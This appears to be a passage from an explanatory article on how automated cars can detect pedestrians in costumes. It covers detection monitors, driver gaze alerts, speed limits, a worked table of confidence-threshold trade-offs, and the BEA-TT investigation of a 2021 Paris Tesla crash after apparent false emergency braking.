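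A driverless car would need the opposite response to an unfamiliar object, such as slowing down until its sensors can measure the object better. But even that would not help a person whom the detector missed. SMIRK's monitor receives an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. Ilyas and colleagues point out that many other monitors have the same limitation, because they score only the rectangles that a detector has already drawn. These monitors therefore have nothing to score when the detector draws no rectangle around the person in the mascot suit.

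### FuzzRisk, a check based on distance

A monitor can find missed people only if it searches the scene independently. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a depth network, which estimates the distance to every point in an ordinary camera image. The program looks for abrupt changes in distance, which usually mark the edge of an object. It uses the inverse of the distance, so a change 10 m away stands out nine times as strongly as an equal change 30 m away. It also subtracts an average view of the road so that the road surface doesn't count as an object.

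The program then compares the nearby outlines with the detector's list of objects. If an outline has no matching detection, or the two distances don't match, a set of rules raises a risk score that ranges from 0 to 1. The car starts to slow down when the score goes above 0.5.

Liao and colleagues ran the depth method on recorded street scenes. It recovered 521 of the 1,253 objects that the detector had missed (42%) in scenes with rare objects, and 30% in ordinary traffic. In one recording, the detector kept missing a person in a wheelchair, but the depth method found the person and raised the risk score.

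At night the method again recovered 30% of missed objects, but it retrieved only 19% of the objects the detector had correctly found, compared with 75% in ordinary traffic. The low light gave the depth network less visual information.

They also tested the program in a simulated car park, where an automated car approached a cow that its detector did not recognise. The car slowed down in time with the monitor, but would have hit the cow without it. Across their simulated scenarios, the researchers report that the car avoided more than 80% of collisions. They don't say how often it slowed down needlessly, which matters little at parking speed but a lot on a main road.

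If the depth method recovered 42% of the people in costumes that a detector missed, it would reduce a 95% miss rate to 55%. This is only an illustration, because none of the test scenes is known to contain a costume. In one respect, a mascot is easier to detect by depth than flat debris, because a tall figure in front of a distant background produces a sharp change in distance.

The three approaches to unfamiliar objects are hard to rank by their results. Ilyas and colleagues used real photographs but did not connect their detector to a car. Taha and colleagues used only simulated scenes, and their scores also depend on how accurately the detector places each object. Only the FuzzRisk work includes braking, and only in a simulator. The approaches could complement each other, because the depth check might find a person that even a detector with an extra class missed.

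### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring has an advantage over every measure that improves the detector, because it does not depend on detecting the pedestrian. A camera on the dashboard or steering column estimates where the driver is looking, and the system sounds an alert if the driver looks away from the road for too long. The driver may then look up before the person in the costume steps off the kerb.

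In the earlier example, a driver who looked away for 30% of the time in 5-second glances had a 20% chance of looking up too late to stop. An alert after 2 seconds that brought the driver's eyes back half a second later would limit each glance to 2.5 seconds. The chance would then fall to about 10%, even if the driver still looked away for 30% of the time. It would fall further if the alerts also led the driver to look away less.

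A gaze camera helps less if drivers learn to glance up just long enough to silence its alert, much as the Tesla drivers in the MIT study did just enough to stop the steering-wheel reminders. It also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about a phone call. If the alert sounds whenever drivers check a mirror or a side street, they may switch it off or ignore it.

### Lower speeds, closed streets and reports of misses

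Driving at 30 km/h instead of 40 reduces the chance of serious or fatal injury in an unbraked collision from 33% to 16%. Over 5 km of residential streets, this adds 2.5 minutes to a journey.

A lower speed gives an inattentive driver little extra time. The pedestrian still takes 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path. The car needs less time to brake, but this raises the longest safe glance only from 1.7 to 1.9 seconds. The lower speed helps mainly by making an impact milder.

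The operator of a driverless fleet can go further and keep its cars off certain streets on certain dates. At the rate given earlier, 20 conflicts per million kilometres, 2,000 taxis each driving 50 km on streets full of trick-or-treaters would have two conflicts with people in costume. If the taxis' software missed half of these people, keeping the taxis off those streets would prevent one collision and eliminate 100,000 km of trips.

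But some passengers would then drive themselves or take an ordinary taxi. If human drivers made all the same trips and failed to avoid 5% of conflicts, they would cause 0.1 collisions, so closing the streets would still prevent a net 0.9. If the driverless cars missed fewer than 5% of people in costume, closing the streets would cause more collisions than it prevented. So an operator needs to know how often its cars miss people in costume to tell whether the restriction helps.

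Cars with drivers could supply that figure by reporting each time a driver brakes hard for something the software has not detected. If a million cars each drove 5 km on such streets on Halloween evening, they would have about 100 conflicts with people in costume. If the software missed the person in half of these conflicts, and drivers braked hard in 95% of those cases, the cars would record about 47 misses in one night. Staff would have to separate these from other hard braking. The manufacturer would also need strict privacy rules, because it would be collecting images of children in the street.

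### How many false stops a lower threshold causes

The cheapest way to detect more pedestrians is to lower the detector's confidence threshold, which needs no new hardware. The table shows the trade-off with false stops over a billion kilometres of town driving, based on 10,000 conflicts with pedestrians, one of which involves a pedestrian in a costume. Drivers fail to act in 5% of conflicts, and an undetected pedestrian then has a 33% chance of serious injury. One false stop in 2,000 causes a serious injury, for example when another vehicle hits the car from behind. The 33% comes from the adult injury curve at 40 km/h, and the other values are assumptions.

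| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, ordinary clothes | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Miss rate, costume | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| False stops | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Serious injuries to people in ordinary clothes | 16.5 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Serious injuries to people in costume | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Serious injuries from false stops | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| **Total serious injuries** | 17.0 | 16.6 | 108 |

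Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 barely changes the total, because the extra false stops cancel most of the benefit. Lowering it to 0.05 multiplies the total by more than six. People in costume do not visibly affect any of the totals, so a manufacturer that chose one threshold for all driving would have no reason to consider them.

The result is different on a Halloween street with 20 costumed conflicts per million kilometres and cars travelling at 30 km/h. There, a threshold of 0.25 prevents about 24 serious injuries to people in costume per billion kilometres, and the additional false stops cause 4.5. A threshold of 0.05 would prevent 72 but cause about 100. A manufacturer could therefore justify using the car's map and calendar to lower the threshold moderately on residential streets that evening.

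When a detection is doubtful, a car can also slow gently instead of stopping. Slowing at 2 m/s² for one second brings a car from 40 to 33 km/h and reduces the chance of serious injury from 33% to 20%. A following driver can easily cope with this, though passengers might tire of it if it happened every few minutes.

### What the Paris crash established

The clearest documented case of harm after an apparent false stop is a crash in Paris on 11 December 2021. The French land transport accident investigation bureau (BEA-TT) examined it in *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024). A taxi driver was travelling along the avenue d'Ivry in a Tesla Model 3 with three members of his family. He was driving without Autopilot when the automatic emergency braking slowed the car sharply.

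According to BEA-TT, the driver probably mistook the automatic braking for an electric car's normal slowing and pressed the accelerator hard to keep moving, without realising how hard. That cancelled the braking, and the car shot forward. He panicked and kept his foot down. He steered into a cycle lane to avoid the traffic ahead and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, where the speed limit was 30 km/h. The car then hit street furniture at about 140 km/h, including a glass recycling container that burst. About twenty people at the junction were injured.

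The investigators identified the main cause of the death as the driver's failure to realise that he was pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Two other factors contributed: the accelerator could cancel the automatic braking, and the driver did not know the car well. The investigators called the braking "probably" unwarranted because the driver had noticed no obstacle nearby, but they did not conclude that it caused the death. The crash shows how a false stop can start a dangerous chain of events, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

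BEA-TT asked Tesla to stop drivers from cancelling emergency braking with the accelerator. Tesla (2025) refused, arguing that drivers must be able to end braking triggered by mistake when other vehicles are close behind, especially above 70 km/h, where a rear-end collision could be fatal. It added that UN Regulation 152 requires carmakers to let drivers interrupt the braking. France's energy and climate directorate, DGEC, also opposed the change, saying that a safety system must not prevent drivers from controlling the car through conscious actions.

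The regulation allows the driver to cancel the braking with an action that indicates awareness of the emergency. In Paris, the driver pressed the pedal without that awareness, and the car could not detect this. Removing the override would have prevented this mistake, but it would also leave other drivers unable to cancel false stops. Lowering the detection threshold to protect people in costume causes more false stops, which makes the override harder to remove.
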